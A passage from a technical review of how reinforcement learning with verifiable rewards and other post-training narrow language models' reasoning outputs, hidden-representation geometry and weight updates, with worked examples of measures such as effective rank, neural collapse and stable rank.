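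In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR and tracked how its reasoning changed. They sampled 32 solutions to each of 300 training problems. The solutions steadily became less varied in wording, meaning and logical relations over 200 training steps. This happened with both GRPO and DAPO, although DAPO includes a measure to encourage exploration. When they clustered recurring fragments of algebra and logic, 45 per cent of the training problems had at most two reasoning structures, compared with 22 per cent of problems outside the training set. Written reasoning therefore narrowed most on the problems the model had practised, but most problems still had more than one structure.

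### Convergence on one learned format

Qwen's developers have not published its training data, so following that one model doesn't reveal which routes it learned in pretraining. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) therefore pretrained their own models from scratch, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The data combined general mathematical text with up to three sets of worked problems, each in its own format. TinyGSM solves problems in a Python function with a fixed name, OpenMathInstruct1 puts code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary prose. A simple text search could show which format a solution followed.

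They next trained the models on GSM8K problems with rewards for correct answers, mostly using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Within the first pass through the problems, a 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three formats switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format. Its accuracy rose fastest during the same period, and Pass@64 declined slightly towards the end. Models pretrained on other mixtures also converged on one format.

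The winning format was usually the most accurate one, but neither accuracy nor frequency settled the matter:

- One small model initially wrote 62 per cent of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28 per cent in TinyGSM's. Training moved it to TinyGSM.
- Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining. The initial shares were similar and TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate, yet the model converged on OpenMathInstruct1, and its overall accuracy fell.
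- A model with 1 billion parameters converged on prose, although prose was its least common format at the start and TinyGSM its more accurate one.

*Select and Improve* (2026) explains such amplification as selection. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning matched each type of problem to the reasoning pattern that solved it best, so training mostly on one type made one pattern dominate. This explanation fits most of the *Echo Chamber* runs, but it doesn't explain why a model would converge on its less accurate format.

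The degree of narrowing depended on the training method. With a KL penalty ten times as strong, the small PPO model kept some prose solutions, reached about the same accuracy and had a steady Pass@64. GRPO still converged on TinyGSM under the stronger penalty. Expert iteration samples solutions from the model, then restarts SFT from the original base model using the correct ones. It shifted the model only mildly towards one format, but accuracy was also lower.

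Zhao and colleagues knew exactly what data their models were trained on, so their study is the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can concentrate a model on one of several kinds of solution it has learned. In this study, though, the kinds of solution were different formats. A model can drop a format and keep the method, since a Python function and a paragraph of prose may contain the same calculations in the same order. The models were also much smaller than those in most other studies of RLVR.

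Convergence did not always reduce the number of problems a model could solve. The 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on all three formats had a Pass@64 of 25 per cent on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 before training on GSM8K, and 38 per cent after. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found true gains in Pass@128 on synthetic tasks, but only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were difficult but within reach. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) attributes most of the narrowing usually blamed on reinforcement learning to an earlier SFT stage. SFT can't be the whole explanation, since Yue and colleagues saw Pass@256 fall in a run that started directly from a base model.

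### Different methods or different wording

To count methods separately from wording, someone has to decide when two solutions differ in method. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) defined approaches as different if they use different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or view it from a different perspective, such as coordinates instead of pure geometry. Seventeen people with engineering-related degrees labelled 80 pairs of correct solutions. Two people labelled each pair, and they agreed on 80 per cent of the pairs.

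Standard measures often disagreed with these labels. When Lee and colleagues lightly rewrote solutions, for example by changing y = mx + b to mx − y + b = 0, pairs that used the same approach scored as less similar than pairs that used different approaches, on both word overlap and sentence embeddings. They did not test chrF, but it presumably has the same fault.

They then had GPT-5.2 group correct solutions by approach. Its judgments matched the human labels 85 per cent of the time, and repeating the analysis with a Claude model as the judge gave the same conclusions. The test used 150 problems that allow several approaches. After 100 steps of GRPO, the expected number of approaches among 16 correct solutions fell from 2.30 to 1.79 in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and from 1.96 to 1.76 in the 7-billion-parameter version. Since only correct solutions counted, the fall can't be explained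 by the removal of errors. The range of methods did narrow, but only modestly, at least after such short training.

More varied text can hide this narrowing. The training method DIVER rewards a model for differences in wording between its solutions. It maintained textual variety, but the number of approaches fell to about 1.52 at both model sizes, lower than with ordinary GRPO. Late in the 3-billion-parameter run, about 81 per cent of the gain in textual variety came from greater variation among solutions that used the same approach.

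*DyJR* (2026) also used a language model as judge, to count the different strategies among 16 solutions to each of 50 problems. Solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO used an average of 1.3 strategies per problem, and at least two on only 12 per cent of the problems. The paper's own training method, designed to preserve diversity, raised the average to 2.2. These counts include coherent but incorrect attempts, so they aren't comparable with those of Lee and colleagues.

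### Counting every possible route

In the number game Countdown, players must reach a target using each given number once. For example, they can make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 with 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 or 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A program can list every solution, so similarity scores and judges are not needed. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on the game with PPO. They sampled 320 answers to each of 150 new problems and measured the share of all possible solutions that appeared.

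| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Share of solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| 150 | 0.323 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |

The model's range of solutions first widened and then narrowed. Comparing only the first and last rows would miss this, because the base model rarely wrote an answer in a valid format and so found few solutions. The share of solutions found fell from 0.564 to 0.286 even on the 58 problems that the model solved at both step 50 and step 275, so the later narrowing did not come only from failing at harder problems.

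Most of the change occurred before the first arithmetic operator. Zhou and Li compared the probabilities of known valid solutions at steps 25 and 275. Tokens up to the first operator became about 90 times less probable on average (a fall of 4.50 nats), while later tokens became about 1.3 times less probable (0.28 nats).

The trained model could still finish many routes that it rarely or never began on its own. When Zhou and Li supplied the first number and operator, such as "4 ×", the model completed a valid solution with that opening 21 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent without the help. They also tested 28 openings that the model had used at step 50 but never in 320 samples at step 275. With the opening supplied, it succeeded 53 per cent of the time at step 275 and 48 per cent at step 50, a difference that could be due to chance.

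Longer mathematics problems show a similar pattern, although Zhou and Li could not list every solution to them. In one GSM8K problem, a baker ends up with 110 cookies, and the solver must find how many he baked the year before. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model worked backwards from 110 in 10 of its 59 correct solutions. Its RLVR version never did so in 64 attempts and usually set up an equation instead.

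Countdown also allows a cleaner test of whether SFT expands the range of routes. Zhou and Li trained an instruction-following version of the 3-billion-parameter model on examples from their solver. With one example solution per problem, the model found 47 per cent of all solutions to new problems, and with eight it found 77 per cent. The variety SFT adds therefore depends heavily on the variety in its examples.

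### Written steps and internal computation

All these measures are based on text. Matsutani and colleagues used one sentence encoder for all four models because each model's hidden representations lie in a different space, which makes graphs built from them hard to compare. *Topology of Reasoning* (2025) built graphs from hidden representations and found more loops in a reasoning model than in its base model. This matches the text-based result of Matsutani and colleagues, who found more small loops between written steps after both reinforcement learning and SFT, and who link these loops to backtracking and checking.

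Despite that agreement, a written step may not correspond to a single internal computation. The GPT-2 experiments on overlapping circuits showed that different sets of connections can produce the same answer, so two identical sentences may come from different mechanisms. A model could also use one mechanism to substitute values into equations across many different written solutions, and that mechanism might stay unchanged while the model's choice of methods narrows.

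## Narrowing of hidden representations

Written text is a poor guide to the computation behind it, so researchers have to measure a model's hidden representations directly to learn how training changed it internally. They usually run the same texts through every saved version of the model, record the hidden representation of a token in each text, and calculate how many directions the recorded points spread over. The result depends on the measure used, because measures differ in how much weight they give to directions along which the points vary only slightly.

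### Covariance and its eigenvalues

Suppose a hidden representation has d numbers, and we record it for M texts. The result is a table F with M rows and d columns. After we subtract each column's mean, the covariance matrix is

S = FᵀF / M

The diagonal entries of S are the variances of the d numbers, and the other entries measure how much each pair varies together. The eigenvectors of S are perpendicular directions along which the points' coordinates are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its eigenvector.

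For example, when d = 2 and the covariance matrix has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), both numbers have a variance of 5, but they mostly move together. The eigenvalues are 9, for the direction in which both rise, and 1, for the direction in which one rises as the other falls, so 90 per cent of the variance lies along a single direction.

### Effective rank and related measures

Write pᵢ for the share of the total variance that lies along direction i. Effective rank, which machine-learning papers often call RankMe, is

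exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The participation ratio is (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. It equals 1 / Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is that direction's share of the total variance. This is the same calculation as the effective number of options for a policy, with shares of variance in place of probabilities. Both measures equal n when n directions or options have equal shares, and fall as the shares become uneven.

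| Shares of variance | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.56 | 1.92 |
| 0.7, then 0.001 for each of 300 directions | 10.2 | 2.04 |

The last two rows show how effective rank and the participation ratio differ. In both rows, 30 per cent of the variance lies outside the main direction, spread over three directions in one and 300 in the other. If training squeezed that variance from 300 directions into three, effective rank would fall from 10.2 to 2.56, while the participation ratio would fall only from 2.04 to 1.92. Neither measure depends on overall scale, so both stay the same if every point moves halfway towards the mean.

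A third measure, αReQ, describes how quickly the eigenvalues fall when ranked from largest to smallest. It assumes a power law, λᵢ ∝ i^(−α), and estimates α. The tenth direction has a tenth of the largest variance if α is 1, and a hundredth if α is 2. With 1,000 directions that followed the law exactly, effective rank would be about 180 if α were 1 and about 5 if α were 2. A higher αReQ therefore means a narrower representation.

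Anisotropy is the tendency of representations to point in similar directions, and researchers usually measure it as the average cosine similarity between pairs of representations. It can be high just because the mean of the representations is far from zero. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but after we subtract their mean they point in opposite directions and the cosine is −1. Anisotropy figures are therefore hard to interpret unless we know whether the mean was subtracted first.

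### Collapse, expansion and compression in pretraining

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked effective rank and αReQ through the training of several open models. For pretraining, they used checkpoints of OLMo-2 (1 and 7 billion parameters) and Pythia (160 million to 12 billion). They computed both measures from the last layer's representations of the final token in each of 15,000 passages of web text.

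The training loss fell almost steadily, but effective rank fell, rose and fell again. The first fall was rapid and came while the learning rate (the size of the training steps) was still increasing. Early in training, the models also produced very repetitive text. After 1,000 steps, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 continued one opening sentence with "dark, dark, dark" until it reached the length limit. Effective rank then grew two- to threefold, and towards the end of this expansion the models' probabilities most closely matched the frequencies of short phrases in their training text. In the compression that followed, variance became concentrated in the dominant directions, and the models made most of their improvement on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. The larger OLMo-2 showed signs of further expansion and compression late in its run.

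A hidden representation can narrow while a model is improving. Across saved versions of the same model, accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, correlated negatively with effective rank, with coefficients between −0.62 and −0.89. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the saved versions come from successive points in a single training run, and any other quantity that fell during training would also correlate negatively with accuracy.

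To see where the phases might come from, Li and colleagues built a toy model with a linear feature extractor and a linear classifier. It went through all three phases only when two conditions held:

- some classes were more common than others, as some tokens are in text;
- there were fewer feature dimensions than classes, as there are in a language model whose hidden representation is much shorter than its vocabulary list.

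When they removed either condition, the representation expanded and then levelled off. With both in place, gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting parameters in small steps to lower the loss) separated the common classes first, and the representation expanded as the model became more confident about them. By the time the rare classes began to separate, the model had no spare dimensions, so it encoded the new distinctions along directions it was already using. The strongest direction grew faster than the others, and effective rank fell.

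This shows that ordinary training on text can produce compression without a narrow reward. But the derivation assumes that features are linear and that learning from one example doesn't change the model's output on another. Li and colleagues admit that the second assumption is unrealistic for language models.

They also tested whether a model needs the directions with the most variance. When they kept only the top ten directions of Pythia-1B's representations, accuracy on SciQ fell from 0.838 to 0.225, which is no better than guessing among the four options. Keeping 50 directions raised it only to 0.318. Removing just the top ten gave 0.849, slightly above the original score. Results were much the same for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, whose accuracy fell from 0.970 to 0.155 with only the top ten directions and was 0.966 without them.

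Li and colleagues take this as support for measures that use the whole spectrum. It is also evidence against treating effective rank as a measure of how much useful information a representation contains. Effective rank weights each direction by its variance, and here the ten directions with the most variance were nearly useless by themselves and not needed for this task. Effective rank could therefore fall because variance grew in directions that barely matter, while the useful, low-variance directions stayed the same.

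### Opposite changes during SFT, DPO and RLVR

To study post-training, Li and colleagues used Tülu-3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model that the research institute AI2 trained from Llama 3.1 with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Effective rank rose throughout SFT and DPO, and fell throughout RLVR.

They suggest that effective rank rises during DPO because the DPO loss has the same form as a contrastive loss, which trains a network to tell matching examples from non-matching ones. In image models, contrastive training tends to spread representations over more directions. They suggest that the rise during SFT happens because the model makes room to memorise particular instructions and answers. If so, a higher effective rank isn't always desirable. They separately applied SFT to successive saved versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2. The versions with more pretraining had higher effective rank and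 fitted new examples from the fine-tuning dataset better, but did worse on examples from a different dataset.

The rise in effective rank is compatible with the evidence from outputs, where Olmo 3 Think lost diversity during SFT and Olmo 3 Instruct lost it during DPO. The models are different, but both changes could occur even in a single model. Effective rank compares the representations of different texts, so it doesn't measure how many answers the model would give to any one of them. Post-training could raise effective rank by moving the representations of different prompts further apart, while making one answer dominant for each prompt.

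The two levels narrowed together during RLVR. After 2,400 steps, the model did better than its DPO starting point on AMC 2023 at Pass@16 but worse at Pass@256. An intermediate version also beat the final one at Pass@256. Li and colleagues suggest that RLVR confines the model to directions that earn rewards, which limits its search for other solutions.

The evidence linking the drop in effective rank to the drop in Pass@256 is thin. The paper measures effective rank on web text and Pass@k on competition problems, so its measurements don't connect the lost directions to the lost solutions. The results also come from one training run. The toy model can't explain the link, because its compression comes from rare classes competing for space under the pretraining loss, whereas RLVR trains on rewards. The paper describes its findings as "primarily correlational". Testing the link would require keeping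 effective rank up during RLVR, or lowering it without RLVR, and checking whether Pass@256 followed.

Some researchers narrow hidden representations on purpose. The training method in *Right Makes Might* (2026) gives a model extra reward when its correct solutions have similar hidden states at a chosen position. The aim is for different lines of reasoning to end in one shared representation of the decision. There is a precedent in image classifiers, whose hidden representations often narrow in a similar way without extra reward.

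### Neural collapse in classifiers

A classifier can lose nearly all the variety in its last layer and still classify well. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of image network on seven standard datasets. They kept training long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images, and four things happened together:

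- The last-layer representations of all training images in a class converged on a single point, the class mean.
- The class means became equally long, measured from their common centre, and equally far apart.
- The final classifier's weights for each class lined up with that class's mean.
- The network came to choose whichever class had the nearest mean.

With C classes, the cosine between any two class means approaches −1/(C − 1), the lowest value that every pair of C vectors can share. The class means then vary equally along C − 1 directions and not at all along any others. With ten classes, the cosine approaches −1/9, and a network with 512 numbers in its last layer would end with an effective rank and a participation ratio of exactly 9 on its training images.

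Average cosine similarity doesn't detect this collapse if we subtract the mean first. With ten equally common classes, a tenth of all pairs of images share a class and have a cosine of 1, and the rest have a cosine of −1/9. The average is 0.1 − 0.9/9 = 0, the same as for points spread evenly in every direction.

During the collapse, accuracy on new images rose in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, measured from when the network first reached zero training error to the end of training. The median change was only about 0.35 percentage points, and the exceptions were on the datasets with the most classes. One network's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 65.04 to 62.38 per cent. Papyan and colleagues also found that fooling the networks took larger deliberate distortions of an image after the extra training.

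Earlier researchers credited neural collapse with benefits such as better performance on new data, but later work casts doubt on this. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that networks show neural collapse even on images with random labels, where there is nothing general to learn. We therefore can't tell from its presence whether a network will do well on new data.

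Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that representations of training images often collapsed while those of new images did not. They argue that neural collapse results mainly from how networks fit their training data. They also explain why full collapse on new images would be harmful. If a network learns only to separate animals from objects and maps every image to one of two points, a second classifier that uses those points to recognise ten kinds of animal and object can name at most two, so its accuracy can't exceed 20 per cent.

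Real networks came close enough to this that the harm was visible. Hui and colleagues trained a network on the two broad classes, saving versions along the way, and then trained each version further to recognise eight specific kinds. The versions whose representations of the training images had collapsed more did worse on the new task. A similar experiment, in which a network classified handwritten digits first as odd or even and then as ten separate digits, gave the same result. These were small experiments, but they show how narrowing that does no harm on one task can hurt performance on the next.

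### Partial collapse in language models

Predicting the next token is also a classification task, with one class for each token in the vocabulary. In *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), Wu and Papyan give four reasons why language models should still not reach full neural collapse. There are far more tokens than dimensions, so the class means can't all be equally far apart. Some tokens are much more common than others. Most models are also trained on their text only a few times and never approach zero loss. Finally, the same context can have several correct continuations. For example, in TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories, more than half of the sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and only about three-quarters of those continue with a comma.

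Wu and Papyan trained 230 models with 3.4 to 205 million parameters on TinyStories and found that their representations partially collapsed. In larger models and with more training, contexts that led to the same next token had more similar representations, and the average representations for each token (the class means) spread more evenly over the available space. The class means did not line up with the classifier's weights. Models with more collapse predicted new text better.

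Model size could explain that last result, since larger models do better anyway. So Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of one small model that differed only in the order of the training data. The evenness of the class means accounted for about 49 per cent of the variation in loss on new text, and the similarity of representations within a class for about 19 per cent. This suggests a link that doesn't depend on size, but the evidence comes from only one small model after a single pass through the data. Wu and Papyan did not study SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning, where most of the narrowing in outputs occurs.

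Language models represent similarities in meaning, although neural collapse theory predicts otherwise in the simplest balanced case. Long contexts almost never repeat, so nearly every context in the training data has exactly one next token. The theory then predicts that representations depend only on that token.

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, suggest that timing may resolve the puzzle. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on artificial languages. In the simplest one, the model reads an identification number, a shade of red or blue, and a variety of one of four shapes, and must predict one of eight labels, such as "red circle". Although the labels don't indicate that a red circle and a red square share a colour, the model's representations grouped inputs by colour and shape early in training. After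 thousands of passes through the data, this structure faded, and the representations of the eight labels moved towards being equally far apart.

Effective rank would be misleading here, because it would nearly double as the model lost the relations between its categories. In an ideal version of the early arrangement, one direction separates the two colours and three separate the four shapes, with variance shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives an effective rank of about 3.8. Once the eight categories become equally distant labels, they need seven directions with equal variance, so the effective rank rises to 7.

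It is unclear how far this applies to real language models, because they are trained on most of their pretraining text only once or a few times. RLVR runs that repeat the same problems hundreds of times are closer to the experiment in this respect, although they train on rewards rather than labels.

### Successive rounds of fine-tuning

Li and colleagues found that SFT raised effective rank, but *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) reports that SFT lowered it. Liu, Chen and colleagues put Qwen2.5-1.5B through four rounds of SFT. Effective rank, measured as a fraction of the number of dimensions, started at 0.74 and fell to 0.71 after general instructions, 0.66 after mathematics, 0.63 after code and 0.58 after training to refuse unsafe requests. Anisotropy rose from 0.08 to 0.19. A short final round of general instructions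 brought effective rank back up to 0.64, so at least some of the narrowing was easy to undo.

These figures deserve little weight. The main table has no error bars, although the text says the core experiments will be run several times. Parts of the paper read like a study plan, listing the "evidence needed" for each question and how to interpret the results if they come out as expected. The text also says that scores on the target tasks rose at every stage, but the table shows a drop from 67.5 to 66.9 after the code round. The claim that lower rank predicts slower learning later is based on the same data.

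A third study, *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (Janapati and Ji, 2025), helps clarify the disagreement. It measured intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent ways the points can vary locally, by comparing each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a line, the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first, while in 20 dimensions it is only about 3.5 per cent farther. Intrinsic dimension can differ from effective rank. For example, points evenly spaced around a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because they vary only along the curve, but an effective rank of 2.

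| Model | Tülu-3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion, and Llama 2, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | Web passages | Prompts with fixed answers, including mathematics, code and refusals | Prompts from the task in training |
| Tokens | Last token of each passage | Tokens throughout the prompt and answer | Last token of each prompt |
| Layers | Last | Many, with the largest changes in middle and late layers | All, with the largest changes in later layers |
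| Measure | Effective rank | Effective rank as a fraction of dimensions | Intrinsic dimension |
| Change during SFT | Rise | Fall | Usually a rise, sometimes after an early dip |

The choice of layer probably doesn't explain why the results differ, since all three studies found changes in late layers, and these went in different directions. The training method is also an unlikely explanation. Liu and colleagues mostly trained small add-on matrices (LoRA) instead of all the parameters, but so did Janapati and Ji, who usually saw a rise.

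Text and token position are more plausible explanations for the difference. SFT teaches a model to answer in a certain format, and refusal training teaches it to predict the same few phrases after many different prompts. Its hidden states within those answers could become more alike while its states at the end of unrelated web passages spread out. Liu and colleagues measured the answers and Li and colleagues measured only the web passages, so both could be right. Liu and colleagues warn that effective rank depends on the choice of texts, the part of the text and whether one subtracts the mean. Nobody can confirm this explanation from the published figures, because the two groups also used different models and training data.

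Even measurements of the same quantity on similar tasks can conflict. Janapati and Ji found that fine-tuned models had a lower intrinsic dimension than untuned models given worked examples in their prompts. They note that Doimo and colleagues, working at about the same time, generally found that the fine-tuned models had a higher one.

The conflict over SFT may also be smaller than it appears. Tülu's SFT stage used a broad mixture of instructions, so its nearest equivalent in the Qwen sequence is the first round, on general instructions. In that round effective rank fell only from 0.74 to 0.71, about 4 per cent, which could easily be noise. Most of the reported fall came in the later rounds, each of which used a single kind of data. Li and colleagues did not test any comparable training. Measuring the Tülu and Qwen models on both sets of texts would show how much of the remaining difference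 comes from the measurement and how much from the training.

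## Changes in weights and internal circuits

Hidden representations, the results of a network's calculations, can narrow while the parts that produce them stay much the same. Researchers often call those parts "pathways", but the word has three meanings. A pathway can be a set of weights (the parameters that multiply a layer's inputs) that training changes, a chain of connections that carries a computation, or, in some large models, the expert module that the network sends a token to. Training might change few weights and leave every connection in use, or change nearly every weight and leave most experts idle, so a result about one kind of pathway may not hold for the others.

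### Sparse updates

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning, including DPO and similar preference methods. A weight counted as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. The unchanged share ranged from 68.5 per cent in a DeepSeek mathematics model to 96.0 per cent in Eurus, both with 7 billion parameters. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a far larger model that went straight from pretraining to more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, 86.0 per cent of weights were unchanged. SFT typically left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged.

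A sparse update changes only a small share of a model's weights, but it does not make the model sparse, which would require most of the weights to be zero. Suppose four weights start at 0.8, −0.3, 0.5 and 1.2, and training changes only the third, to 0.6. All four weights still multiply their inputs. If an update leaves 96 per cent of the pretrained weights unchanged, that is if anything a reason to expect the model to keep its old abilities.

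The changed weights were spread across the whole network, with a similar share in nearly every weight matrix. The layer normalisation weights, which rescale the hidden representation, hardly changed. The effects on hidden representations may still be uneven. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, studied fine-tuning without rewards and found that representations changed more towards the output in 189 of 190 ordinary runs. This pattern is partly explained by later layers tending to receive larger updates. When Billa forced every layer to change by the same proportion, the pattern remained in some models and disappeared in others.

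Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training from the same starting models, but froze every weight that had not changed the first time. On average, the new models did slightly better than the ones trained without freezing. They scored 41.9 per cent against 40.3 after DPO, and 72.2 against 69.8 after PRIME, an online method that also rewards intermediate steps. However, the list of weights to train came from a finished run, so the experiment does not show whether anyone could have chosen them beforehand.

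Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, did choose them beforehand. For each weight θᵢ they estimated a quantity called the diagonal Fisher information:

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log π(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)²

The average is over answers y that the model generates. Fᵢ is high if a small change to the weight noticeably changes their probability. They prove that the expected gradient on a weight can't exceed √Fᵢ times a factor that depends on the training signal. In RLVR, this factor is the typical spread of the reward among answers to the same problem, which is 0.5 if the model solves every problem half the time. A weight with a very low Fᵢ therefore gets a small gradient whichever answers earn the reward.

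Training only the 0.1 per cent of weights with the highest Fᵢ in Qwen3-1.7B-Base kept 85 per cent of the improvement that full training gave on a set of mathematics problems. Training 5 per cent of the weights kept 99 per cent. Randomly chosen sets of the same size did much worse. A small part of the network is evidently enough to learn this task, but the paper points out that other small parts might work too, so the result doesn't mean that the model depends on one particular part.

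Separate training runs also tend to change the same weights. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained one model twice with different random seeds, about 60 per cent of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7 per cent by chance. When they varied the data and the algorithm as well as the seed, 59.1 per cent of the weights that DPO changed also changed under PRIME, compared with 23.0 per cent by chance. They suggest that a pretrained model contains a structure that different kinds of training partly share.

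### How rounding hides small changes

Much of this sparsity comes from how computers store weights. Reinforcement learning software commonly uses bfloat16 (BF16), a number format with only 8 significant bits. If a weight changes by less than about 1/256 of its size, its BF16 value usually stays the same.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) compared this threshold with the size of a training step. Adam, the usual optimiser, typically moves each weight by about the learning rate at each step, which was 0.000003 in their runs. A weight of 0.02 has to move by roughly 0.00008 before its BF16 value changes, which takes about 26 such steps in the same direction. The software normally keeps a more precise copy of each weight, where small changes can build up until they are large enough to change the BF16 value.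 In models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, about 99 per cent of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99 per cent kept the same BF16 value.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured how much the choice of format matters by training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO and counting the weights that changed in an average step.

| Number format | Weights that changed |
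|---|---|
| FP32 (32 bits) | 99.46% |
| FP16 (16 bits, finer than BF16) | 2.43% |
| BF16 (16 bits) | 0.61% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 0.07% |

These figures are for single steps, and small changes can accumulate over a whole run. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) therefore provide the more relevant test in *RL's Razor*. They repeated their training in 32-bit precision and got models that performed identically, with no sparsity in their updates. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't need sparse updates to work, at least in their experiments, which mostly used a 3-billion-parameter language model.

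Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, agree that rounding makes updates look sparser but argue that it is only part of the explanation. The gap between neighbouring BF16 values grows with the size of the weight, so a fixed tolerance such as 0.00001 can miscount which weights changed. They used a test suited to the format and found that RLVR left 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged, while SFT left 0.6 to 18.8 per cent unchanged. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity, as one would expect if rounding had hidden the smaller changes.

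Zhu and colleagues argue for a further cause, based on where the visible changes occur. They compared five models that different groups had trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, using different data and several RLVR methods. In one layer, 55 to 60 per cent of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37 to 47 per cent expected by chance. The changes also formed stripes along the rows and columns of the weight matrices. The researchers propose that each training step stays close to the current policy, and that the structure of the pretrained weights steers the step away from each matrix's strongest directions. When they rotated weight matrices in a way that preserved the model's function, the overlap disappeared.

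However, rounding alone could produce some of this overlap. The threshold depends on a weight's size, and all runs from the same model start with the same large and small weights. Even if the underlying changes were random, the small weights would be the most likely to show a change in every run. Rotating a matrix changes which of its weights are small, so it would remove this kind of overlap too. The Fisher experiment is better evidence that something besides rounding matters. Nearly every weight gets a gradient, but the large gradients are concentrated in a predictable minority. Before any training, the 1 per cent of weights with the highest Fᵢ included 47 per cent of the 1 per cent with the largest gradients.

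Whatever its cause, update sparsity is a poor predictor of how much outputs narrow. The Olmo 3 Think model lost its output diversity during SFT, which usually changes nearly every weight, while the RL-Zero line, which had only reinforcement learning, kept most of its diversity.

### Full rank and random noise

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the rank of the updates was 99.2 to 99.8 per cent of the maximum possible. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it uses. A sparse matrix can have full rank. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else is 99.9 per cent zeros but has a rank of 1,000. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning changes a minority of the weights but uses almost all the available directions, which seems to count against narrowing.

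But random noise has nearly full rank too, as Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, points out. Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B and counted the directions in which the update was at least 1 per cent as strong as in its strongest direction. The SFT update scored 97.3 per cent of the maximum and pure noise scored 99.6 per cent. A measure called stable rank separated them much more clearly:

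stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Here σ₁ is the update's strength in its strongest direction, σ₂ in the next, and so on. If an update has a strength of 3 in one direction and 0.3 in 99 others, all 100 directions pass the 1 per cent test, but the stable rank is only about 2. The SFT update's stable rank was 0.097 of its maximum, compared with 0.436 for noise. The update therefore had a few strong directions and many weak ones. Altaf found the same pattern in 13 pairs of public models with up to 8 billion parameters.

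Some of the weak directions may be rounding error. In the reinforcement learning stage of OLMo 2, a 1-billion-parameter model, only 3 per cent of the update's directions were stronger than rounding alone could produce. A nearly full-rank update is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning meaningfully changes the weights in many directions.

A low stable rank doesn't show that training taught the model something narrow, either. The most concentrated update in Altaf's experiments came from training on text with scrambled word order, from which a model can learn little. In another test, Altaf swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the DPO examples, so they no longer contained a consistent preference. The stable rank was 0.055, compared with 0.053 for the original examples.

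Measuring the effective rank of the full weight matrices, instead of measuring the update, can't tell us whether a model has lost some of its methods either, because effective rank can barely change even when accuracy collapses. Wu and colleagues argued in 2025 that post-training is superficial because it barely alters the effective rank of a model's weights. Altaf added random noise to the weights of Qwen3-0.6B's base model, matching the noise to the size of the model's real post-training update. The effective rank changed by only 0.5 per cent, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 59.5 per cent to about 5 per cent.

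### Connections between blocks

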